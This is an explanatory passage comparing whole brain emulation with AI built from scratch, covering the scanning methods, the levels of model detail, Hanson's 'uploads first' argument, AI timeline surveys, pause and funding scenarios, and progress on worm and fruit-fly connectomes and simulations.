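# Brain emulation compared with artificial intelligence as a path to superintelligence and space settlement

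## What brain emulation is and how it differs from building AI

Brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer. Researchers would record the brain's structure in fine detail and use that record to build and run a software model. The model should behave much as the original brain did and keep changing with experience. Nobody has done this with a human brain. The running copy would be an emulated person and, if the copying went well, would have the original's memories, skills and temperament. Many authors call the process "whole brain emulation" or "uploading", and the resulting person an "upload" or "em".

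The main alternative to brain emulation is AI built from scratch, which engineers design or train without copying any brain. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Schons explains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that such a model starts with random parameters and predicts the next words of human-written text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the prediction is off. The resulting model can sound very human, even though its training doesn't use measurements of human brains.

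Brain-inspired AI, often called "neuromorphic" in the literature, falls between brain emulation and other kinds of AI. Its designers borrow working principles from the brain, such as a rule by which synapses learn, without copying any particular person's brain. Partial success at emulation could contribute to this approach. A laboratory that understood a small circuit of the cortex well enough to run it might use that circuit as a general learning system long before anybody could copy a whole brain.

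Two more terms describe how capable a system is, whatever its origin. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. A superintelligence is a mind, or a group of minds acting together, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Because this definition includes groups, a large population of emulated people might count as a superintelligence even if none of them were smarter than the person who was copied.

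### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, sets out the standard technical plan. It splits the task into scanning, translation and simulation.

Scanning starts with a dead brain that technicians have preserved with chemicals or frozen. A machine cuts it into sections tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and a microscope images each one. The sections have to be that thin because the finest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that emulation would need images with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

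Translation turns the images into a model. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional block, traces each neuron from slice to slice and identifies the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses. A connectome alone is not enough to simulate a brain, just as a circuit diagram is not enough to simulate a circuit if nobody knows what the components are. The simulation also needs a functional model, the set of rules for how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs and changes over time.

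Getting those rules from a scan is hard. A cell's shape gives some clues, for instance about whether its synapses excite or inhibit the next neuron. But electron microscope images carry little information about neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels, which determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) therefore call for recording neurons' activity in the living animal before the scan, first to set the model's parameters and later to check its predictions. No foreseeable method can record every cell in a mouse's brain, let alone a human's, so researchers hope to learn how structure determines function in small animals and then apply that knowledge to bigger brains.

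In the last step a computer runs the model, updating every neuron and synapse many times a second. The brain model also needs a body, either a virtual one in a virtual world or a robot in the real one. The body converts motor signals into movement and sends sensations back. The emulation needs both because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the body and its surroundings should add little to the computation required. They also expect trouble with movement at first, because the spinal cord does some learning of its own. An emulated brain attached to a generic cord might spend months of subjective time in something like rehabilitation.

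### Why scanning destroys the brain

Every present method that can map a brain's synapses works on dead tissue, and most of them cut it up, mostly because of the physical limits of microscopy. Electron microscopy has the necessary resolution, but even the tilted-beam version for thicker samples reaches only about a micrometre deep, and a human brain is about 150 millimetres wide. Ordinary light microscopy blurs details smaller than about 0.2 micrometres. Expansion microscopy gets round that limit by swelling the tissue with a polymer until light can resolve the synapses, which isn't feasible in a living patient.

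A scanner that left the brain intact would have to work from outside it or from within its blood vessels, without depositing harmful energy or disturbing what it measured. X-rays strong enough to show the necessary detail would injure the tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging is gentler, but water molecules drift in living tissue, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate limits the resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, roughly 150 times the width of the thinnest fibres. Living brains also move. In cats, each heartbeat shifts the brain by 110 to 266 micrometres, and breathing shifts it further.

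They also considered more exotic methods, such as using swarms of tiny machines to map the brain from inside, or surgically replacing it piece by piece with artificial parts. They did not expect gradual replacement to come first, because any technology capable of it could also scan a brain by taking it apart, which is easier. In 2008 they concluded that the prospects for non-destructive scanning did not look good, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe synapse-level mapping as inherently destructive.

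The first emulated people, if there are any, would probably come after their originals rather than live alongside them. They would likely have amnesia for the time just before the scan, because a scan of fixed tissue captures the brain's structure but not its passing patterns of activity. The rest of the mind should survive the interruption. People whose brain activity stopped for a while during near-drowning in cold water have recovered and were still themselves.

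### How much detail the model needs

A model of a brain could in principle track anything from whole regions down to single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scale from John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants. From level 5 to level 10, each level includes what the previous level tracks and adds finer detail.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
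| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as working units, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of individual neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
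| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes lie |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The computing requirement depends enormously on the level chosen. The operations needed per second are the number of parts, times the operations needed to update one part, times the number of updates per second. At level 3, the roadmap assumes 10^13 connections, one operation to update each and 100 updates a second, which makes 10^15 operations per second. At level 5, it assumes 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations to update each and 10,000 updates a second, which makes 10^22, or ten million times as many. By level 10, the total is 10^43. Smaller parts are more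 numerous and also change faster, so the factors tend to grow together.

Moving up the table reduces the computing needed but requires more understanding of the brain. A model at level 2 would be small, but its builders would have to know what each region of the brain computes, which nobody knows. Further down the table, the physics is more familiar, but the difficulty is how much of it must be simulated. In an informal poll by the workshop's organisers, most participants put the necessary detail in levels 4 to 6. Two thought a model higher up the table might be enough, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least to begin with. Even the majority's range runs from 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second, so there was no single estimate of how big a computer would be needed.

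The poll rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that a model of the brain can ignore everything below some practicable level of detail. An emulator can run an old computer game by reproducing the bits and ignoring the electric currents in the original chip, because small variations in the currents don't affect the logic. A model of a turbulent fluid can't safely leave out the small scale, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede in their roadmap that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no level at which the finer detail can be ignored. Whether it has one is still unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues list which biological details are necessary among the field's central unsolved problems, and the candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons signal).

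### Simulation, emulation and a copy of someone in particular

In this field, a simulation only has to match what the original does, while an emulation has to match it by reproducing the internal process that causes it, at some chosen level of detail. Outside the field, the two words are near synonyms.

The roadmap defines simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. The state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output depends on the state: O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, with the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if it also follows the same rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could strictly pass this test, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and the smallest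 initial error then grows. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then do something the original brain might have done, though not always exactly what it would have done.

A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. But if a friend asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an emulation would recall the event or report that it had no such memory. The terminology is not quite settled. Schons classes language models as brain simulations in his guide, but in *Building Brains on a Computer* he withholds even that label because their architecture is so unlike the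 brain's.

The roadmap distinguishes two kinds of emulation. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn, but need not reproduce any particular person. An "individual" emulation's activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. A 2024 simulation from Fudan University was neither. It had as many neurons as a human brain, and its builders extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head. But as Schons points out, the scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so it could not have captured that researcher's memories. The roadmap lists as separate questions, without answering them, whether even a perfect individual emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

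To copy a person, an emulation needs to reproduce how the brain learns as well as how it is wired. Brains learn and remember through plasticity, the changes that experience causes in synapses and wiring. Some changes in synapse strength last a fraction of a second and others last hours, and whole branches of a neuron can grow or retract over months. The simplest models give every synapse a fixed strength. Such a model may respond correctly to a stimulus, which makes it useful for studying a circuit, but as a copy of a person it would be badly impaired, perhaps like a patient who remembers the past but cannot form lasting new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore require full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, in their minimum definition of an emulation.

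### Copying without understanding

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) used a comparison from software to explain how people might copy a brain without first working out how it thinks. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can rewrite it from scratch, which requires knowing what the program does and how, or port it, translating it piece by piece into the new machine's language. Porting requires a good knowledge of the program's original language, but not an understanding of its overall design.

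Building AI from scratch is like rewriting software, while emulating a brain is like porting existing software to a new machine. The behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells corresponds to the language the software is written in. Those making the copy don't need to understand anything above that level, such as how the brain stores a memory of a face or why a certain arrangement of neurons makes someone good at chess. If they reproduce the units and their connections correctly, the copy should have those abilities too.

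The comparison is a good one, but someone still has to learn the language, and researchers have not worked out how to infer what a neuron does from what it looks like. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that some understanding of the higher levels is necessary, if only to recognise which data matter and to tell whether the copy works. The comparison is also dated in its treatment of AI, which Hanson pictured as software that people would have to work out how to write. Developers of language models now use training to produce abilities they could not have written by hand, so emulation is no longer the only way to obtain a capable mind without understanding it.

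### Where opinions divide

People who expect more from emulation disagree with those who expect more from AI on four questions. The oldest is which will arrive first. Hanson thought emulation had a good chance if AI proved hard enough, while others think AI is so far ahead that emulation is unlikely to catch up.

An emulated person would start with only human abilities, but a computer could run that person faster than a biological brain and could copy an experienced lawyer as easily as a file. Whether enough fast copies would amount to a superintelligence, and whether AI would reach superintelligence with far less computing, depends a good deal on how much detail an emulation needs.

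The third dispute is about safety. Minds copied from people might keep human values that an AI built from scratch would lack. Schons took up brain emulation largely hoping to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but has become less certain that it would, given how fast AI is developing. Another concern is that half-finished emulation research would mainly help to build brain-inspired AI.

The last question is whether emulated people or artificial minds with no human original would settle space. Hanson noted early on that it is not obvious that even emulated people would. Those who ran fast would experience a voyage as far longer than passengers today would, which might deter them. But they could travel as a signal if a computer at the destination could receive them.

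## The argument that brain emulation could come first

The best-known case for emulation arriving first is Hanson's, in *If Uploads Come First*. He had spent nine years in AI research and had come to suspect that designing a mind was extraordinarily hard, though he noted that many AI researchers disagreed. Most of the 1994 essay describes what a society of emulated people would be like. The argument about timing takes up only a few paragraphs near the start, and it comes down to four premises:

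1. Designing an intelligent system from scratch may turn out to be one of the hardest design tasks people ever take on.
2. Computers will keep improving anyway, and will match the processing power of a human brain well before anyone knows how to program them with human-level intelligence.
3. Researchers can learn how small units of the brain behave while they remain ignorant of how the whole brain is organised.
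4. A model that gets every unit and connection roughly right will behave like the brain it came from.

If all four hold, somebody could port a brain to a computer before anybody could design a mind.

Hanson expected good software to lag behind hardware because it usually had. In 1994 people could do far more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could, because programmers had kept learning how to use it. He also argued that a workable model of each of the brain's units should exist, though it might be hard to find, because physics is local and finite and a brain keeps working when slightly disturbed. The science writer John Horgan later asked him, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, how engineers could emulate something that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees, and that engineers have already built working replacements for many body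 parts that science only partly understands.

He also expected investors to fund brain emulation, because they could copy emulated workers, who could earn wages as long as no AI could do human work.

The premises don't quite settle which would come first, though. Even if AI is very hard and emulation is possible, AI could still come first if emulation is harder. Hanson started from the idea that the brain is so complex that progress in understanding it may be slow. That supports his claim that minds are hard to design, but it is also a reason to expect trouble with emulation, unless the brain's small units are far easier to understand than the whole. To say which would come first, he needed some estimate of how long AI would take, and in 1994 he had only his impression.

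### An estimate from rates of progress

In 2012 Hanson presented a paper at an AI conference for the first time in 21 years and wrote about it in a blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7 per cent of the sentences true. He guessed that in twenty years AI had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best, and that progress hadn't noticeably sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

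If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in n years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes n/f years. Covering 10 per cent in twenty years implies a total of 200 years, and covering 5 per cent implies 400. Subtracting the twenty years already spent leaves 180 to 380 years, roughly the two to four centuries that Hanson gave in a talk called *The Age of Em*. With that much time, an emulation project could run a hundred years late and still come first.

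The estimate rests on a small, informal sample. Over the next five years Hanson put his question to about fifteen experts he met at workshops and private events. But he asked only people with at least twenty years in a field, and he asked about each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could use hindsight to pick out the areas that had gone well.

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), the research group AI Impacts turned the answers into dates. It did the same for a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and got very different results.

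| Who answered | Number of people | Median years to human level, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years in the field | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 |

Differences in experience seem to explain part of the gap. Most of the progress may have been recent, so people with long careers included the slow years in their averages, or newcomers may overrate the advances they have seen. AI Impacts leaves both explanations open. Only eight people in the 2016 survey had been in their field for twenty years, so the figure of 142 is weak evidence for either.

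The method also assumes a steady pace. Of the nine people who told Hanson about the pace in their field, four thought it was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent reported acceleration. If progress is accelerating, extrapolating in a straight line can greatly overestimate the time remaining. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years and reaches its target after forty has covered only about a thousandth of the distance after twenty. A straight-line extrapolation from that point would predict another 20,000 years instead of the correct twenty.

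Computing power has grown in roughly that way. If the computing power available to AI researchers grew a thousandfold during the twenty years that Hanson's experts were judging, then another 372 years of business as usual would multiply it by about 10^56. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation than that, so it's hard to believe that AI needs so much.

There may not be a single distance to human-level AI, either. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers by subfield. Aaron Dollar estimated that robotic grasping had moved less than 1 per cent of the way to human level in twenty years. Claire Cardie's estimate for natural language processing was 20 per cent, and Boi Faltings thought that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level two decades before. On the straight-line method, those answers give more than 2,000 years for grasping,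 a century for language and no wait for constraint problems. Whether the slow fields or the fast ones set the date for AGI depends on how far skill in one carries over to the others. Hanson's sample couldn't show that, but in language models skill has since carried over a good deal, from writing prose to writing software.

### How the premises have fared

Hanson may have been right that designing a mind is one of the hardest tasks there is, and nobody has done it. But developers who train large networks no longer have to design a mind, and the networks' abilities have improved fast. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day.

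METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a model can finish about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, but cautions that the 2025 figure may reflect a single jump from the release of OpenAI's o3 model. Even doubling every 210 days is incompatible with a forecast that adds the same small percentage every twenty years, at least for software. The trend is weaker evidence about abilities that are harder to measure. In a later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research expects the strongest short-term gains on software tasks that are easy to check and don't need much original thinking.

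The prediction about hardware has held up well, but AI has benefited from faster computers more than emulation has. In one 1994 calculation, Hanson assumed that running a brain model at normal speed would take 10^15 instructions per second. About fifteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, can perform that many arithmetic operations per second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo whose author relied heavily on Claude for the estimates and the writing, cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. A detailed emulation would need far more computing power than Hanson assumed, but computing power isn't what holds emulation back. AI developers have used the extra power to train larger networks on more data.

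AI progress has had less effect on the modelling of small brain units. According to the memo, scientists have had the complete connectome of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but nobody has emulated the animal faithfully. So nobody has fully tested, even in a worm, whether correctly modelled parts together produce the right behaviour. AI does help with some of the work, such as tracing neurons through microscope images, where software is improving quickly. But neurons grown in a dish still take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them.

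The first popular language models didn't change Hanson's mind. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years. He wrote that exciting demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950, and that some had persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983. He preferred to track AI's share of world income, which had long been tiny and was rising very slowly. Even so, he thought emulation only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

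"Very slowly" no longer describes the trend in his preferred indicator. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's revenue in 2026 was growing at an annualised 8,400 per cent. That rate can't last long, and AI still earns only a small part of the world's income.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause*, Hanson also argues that new ideas arrive in proportion to the size of the economy, and that falling fertility will shrink the population, and the economy with it, starting in about thirty years. If the economy doubles every D years before the turn and halves every H years after it, its total output during the decline equals what D × log₂(1 + H/D) further years of growth would have produced. With D at 23.9 and H at 60, that comes to about 43 years. Adding the first thirty gives 73 years' worth of innovation before a pause that could last centuries. Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge"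 to achieve human-level AI with that much innovation. But emulation would face the same limit, so if AI proved that slow, emulation might not arrive before the pause either.

More recently, in *This time is always different*, a 2026 post against pausing AI, he calls AIs humanity's descendants and says people are making them in their own image. The post gives no date for human-level AI. He has not abandoned the emulation scenario, and gave a talk on it in Puerto Rico, again called *The Age of EM* (2026).

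### What would have to happen now

Emulation could still come first if AI stalls short of general ability, if governments halt AI for decades, or if emulation gets funding on the scale that AI does now. How long a stall or halt would have to last depends on how long emulation would take. Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, but he acknowledges that he could be off by 20 to 50 years.

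AI progress could plausibly stall. Since 2024, companies have got much better results from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. 80,000 Hours estimates in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from letting the models reason for longer. Companies can't increase reasoning time by that much again until manufacturers supply many more and faster chips. Wiblin (2026) reports from an interview recorded in July that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

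For emulation to come first, AI would have to stay short of general ability until about 2050, and possibly much longer, so a decade-long stall would not be enough. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 75 per cent chance that AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, will arrive by 2045. On his numbers, AGI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving later, and the chance that emulation comes first must be lower still, because emulation would also have to arrive before AGI does. Other forecasters have recently moved towards earlier dates. In 2026 Redwood Research raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 per cent to a little under 30.

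The kind of stall would also matter. If AI stopped improving at a point where it could trace neurons and write simulation code but couldn't replace a scientist or a lawyer, emulation researchers would have excellent tools, and an emulated lawyer would still be worth paying for. This is close to the world Hanson described in 1994 and is probably the best case for his argument today. Its weakness is that half-finished emulation research might also restart AI progress.

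A moratorium, an enforced halt to developing more capable AI, would remove some of the guesswork about where AI will stall, but it would have to last for decades if it began before AGI. Hanson observed in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on emulation would only delay it, because some country would go ahead. The same problem applies to a ban on AI. Enforcing the ban could also hinder emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each emulated person would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, so governments that enforced the ban by restricting large computing clusters would have to exempt emulation.

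The calls to slow AI in 2026 were for a much shorter delay. About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for an "extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

At today's level of AI, a pause of a year or two would make almost no difference to which arrives first, since emulation is probably decades away. It could matter once AGI existed and could run the emulation programme itself. The forum memo estimates that the first human emulation would then take roughly six months at the very best, and more likely over a year. Researchers would need three to twelve months to work out how neurons and synapses change over time, two to four months to emulate a mouse and check the result, and another two to four months to scan a person. Most of these steps have to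 happen in sequence. A pause of Amodei's length at that stage might just allow emulated people to arrive before superintelligence, though still after AGI.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that an immediate halt looks hard to coordinate but still easier than a halt once AI reaches human level. Simple growth models give a reason to think he is right. As *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* points out, they predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. A halt at that point would shut off the source of nearly all growth, and the people best placed to finish an emulation quickly would have the most to lose from it.

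Funding is the condition that people could bring about most directly. Emulation research receives perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, by the memo's estimate, and employs fewer than 500 people, while AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars. Money could clearly buy some of what emulation lacks. Scanning one human brain in a year by expansion microscopy would take a large factory, though a smaller one than the facilities AI companies build. It would need about 16,000 microscopes, built from $1 billion to $2 billion worth of components, and up to 2,000 laboratory workers.

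Money would be less certain to produce the functional model. The memo puts the cost of a million measurements of how neurons change at about $100 million, and of a hundred million measurements at $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the model would need. Experiments also take time, whatever the budget. Schons expects dozens of steps that depend on one another, with many chances of failure, and new laboratories need years to hire and train people. The memo's author concludes that an extra billion dollars would have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. Spending as much as is spent on AI, however, could bring emulation meaningfully closer.

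Spending on that scale seems unlikely while AI keeps improving. The investors in Hanson's essay paid for emulation because emulated people could do work that no machine could. If AI can do most of that work more cheaply, a profit-seeking investor has little reason to back emulation. Such funding is therefore most likely after AI has stalled or governments have stopped it, when emulation would again be the only way to make more minds.

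## How far brain mapping and simulation have come

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. But scientists have mapped several small nervous systems completely, recorded activity in large parts of them and built models that reproduce some behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed this work in five animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded in a living animal |
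|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | About half |
| Adult fruit fly | 130,000 to 140,000 in the brain | Brain and nerve cord, in a male and a female | Most of the brain, but mostly without separating single cells |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain, not yet fully checked | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly checked | Up to a million, twice a second |
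| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, hardly checked | About 100 at once, during surgery |

Researchers mostly observe living neurons with calcium imaging. They engineer the cells to make a protein that glows when calcium rises, as it does when a neuron fires, and film the glow through a microscope. The method can follow huge numbers of cells, but usually at only 1 to 30 frames a second, while some neurons fire more than 200 times a second. Electrodes are fast enough to catch every signal, but they record a few thousand cells at most. No method has captured 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

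### The roundworm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. The first map of its nervous system, published in 1986, took 15 years to make. Its makers traced the cells with coloured pens on printed micrographs and combined sections from five worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals and found that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

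Despite the worm's small size, its neurons are hard to record while it is alive because it twists its whole body as it crawls. Schons notes that its head can swing through nearly twice its own width in a second, which makes individual cells hard to track. For one of the largest data sets, researchers filmed about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, recording each worm for 16 minutes at 1.7 frames a second.

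The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, came out in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, built from tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and drives a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But its builders could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings. The model doesn't learn, and zigzagging is the only behaviour it has reproduced.

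Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. For one type of network, doubling the training data cut the error by about 36%. On that trend, predictions nine times as long would need about 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

Critics of emulation often cite the long failure to emulate the worm. Schons answers that scientists lacked data from living worms, and that a small animal can be harder to record than a large one. This is a fair reply, because optogenetics, the technique of switching neurons on and off with light, wasn't used in worms until 2005, and large recordings came later. But it also means that knowing the wiring alone was not enough to emulate even 300 neurons.

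### The fruit fly

Adult fruit flies walk, fly, fight, learn and sing to their mates, so a model of one has to reproduce much more behavior. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of a female fly's brain, with about 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons and people corrected its mistakes, which took 33 person-years, or about 19 minutes per neuron. In 2018, mapping one neuron took more than 11 hours.

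The FlyWire map left out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two maps published in 2026 include it, one of a female in *Nature* in June and one of a male in *Cell* in September. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the male map, which their team at Google Research helped make. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Having both sexes lets researchers study the circuits behind courtship and aggression. Where the two brains are alike, it also gives a first idea of how much individual flies vary.

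The female map suggests that much of a fly's behaviour starts outside its brain. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on it, compared earlier connectomes to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Her team found that most neurons controlling a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in that part. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops to one another and to the brain. Wilson thinks the loops probably drive most actions, while the central brain supervises.

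Her team estimated each neuron's influence by simulating how signals would spread through the wiring, so experiments still have to confirm what the loops do. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, warned that anatomy might sometimes be misleading. Researchers have already found mismatches between wiring and function in flies and worms.

The brains of living flies are hard to image because they contain air-filled tubes that scatter light. One team surgically removed the tubes and imaged the whole brain 28 times a second. But the images had a depth resolution of only about 10 micrometres, and a typical neuron's cell body in the central brain is 2 to 6 micrometres across. Scientists therefore know far more about the fly brain's wiring than about its activity.

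The leading model of the whole fly brain shows how far wiring can go on its own. Philip Shiu and his colleagues published it in 2024, using the FlyWire map. Each model neuron has a voltage that rises with excitatory input, falls with inhibitory input and otherwise leaks back to its resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

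w(i, j) = W × n(i, j) × s(i)

where n(i, j) is the number of synapses from i to j in the connectome, and s(i) is +1 if neuron i is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. Software had inferred the signs from the appearance of synapses in the microscope images. W is a single constant for the whole brain, and the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

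The team then tested the model on feeding and antenna grooming, comparing its predictions with recordings from real flies and with experiments in which they silenced or activated particular neurons. The model was right on 91 per cent of 164 predictions. That is striking for a model with only one fitted number, and good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function.

But both behaviours are fairly direct responses to a stimulus. The model's neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also omits gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and treats dopamine as simple excitation, although dopamine can change how a whole circuit behaves.

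### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems shared a video of a simulated fly. It followed taste cues towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, walked on and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim and its plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the fly as a combination of brain and body models that others had already published.

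For the brain, Eon used Shiu's 2024 model, whose wiring comes from the FlyWire connectome. Shiu worked on the Eon project too. A second published model supplies vision. Its wiring also comes from a connectome, but its builders set the neurons' other properties by training the model to detect motion in film clips. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physical simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. For walking, Eon lightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing controllers, programs trained to imitate the leg movements of real flies.

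These parts run in a loop, exchanging information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. The fly's leg touches sugar, say, or dust lands on its antennae.
2. The software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
3. Activity spreads through the wiring to a few output neurons. One pair of neuron types steers, another type sets forward speed, others trigger grooming, and a motor neuron triggers feeding.
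4. The body's controllers turn those few signals into coordinated movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The connectome affects when the virtual fly turns, grooms or eats, but it contributes very little to how the legs move. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict much of where the car will go without a model of the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord, and they work in groups. Eon uses only a few of these and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The company calls the virtual fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The escape response to a looming object works in the brain model alone, but not yet in the body.

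Before it had a body, the 2024 brain model made predictions about feeding and grooming, and over 90 per cent of them matched experiments. That figure is not the share of a fly's behaviour that the virtual fly reproduces, and Eon's account includes no comparable score for the fly with its body.

Eon lists many limitations of its simulation, including that the neurons are simplified and that hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely missing. A real fly responds differently to the same sugar depending on whether it has just eaten. The company says nobody should take the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

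The 2026 maps point to a further weakness in Eon's fly. If Wilson is right that local loops through the nerve cord drive most actions, the simulation leaves out the circuits that matter most for movement and replaces them with trained controllers. Running the same body with scrambled wiring would show how much of the behaviour depends on the real wiring, but Eon's account describes no such test. A similar test of the vision model found that it depended heavily on having the right connections and signs.

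Whether the virtual fly counts as an emulation depends partly on the definition. The definition in Zanichelli and colleagues' original report requires full plasticity, so the fly, which can't learn, doesn't qualify. A later web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), has a looser standard. It accepts the simplest kind of spiking neuron, and its summary of the requirements doesn't mention plasticity. Eon's brain model comes much closer to meeting that standard. Shiu co-authored both editions, and the web edition discloses that he holds equity in Eon.

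The plan to emulate a mouse within two years looks very hard to carry out, since no mouse connectome exists. According to Schons, a large American programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### The larval zebrafish

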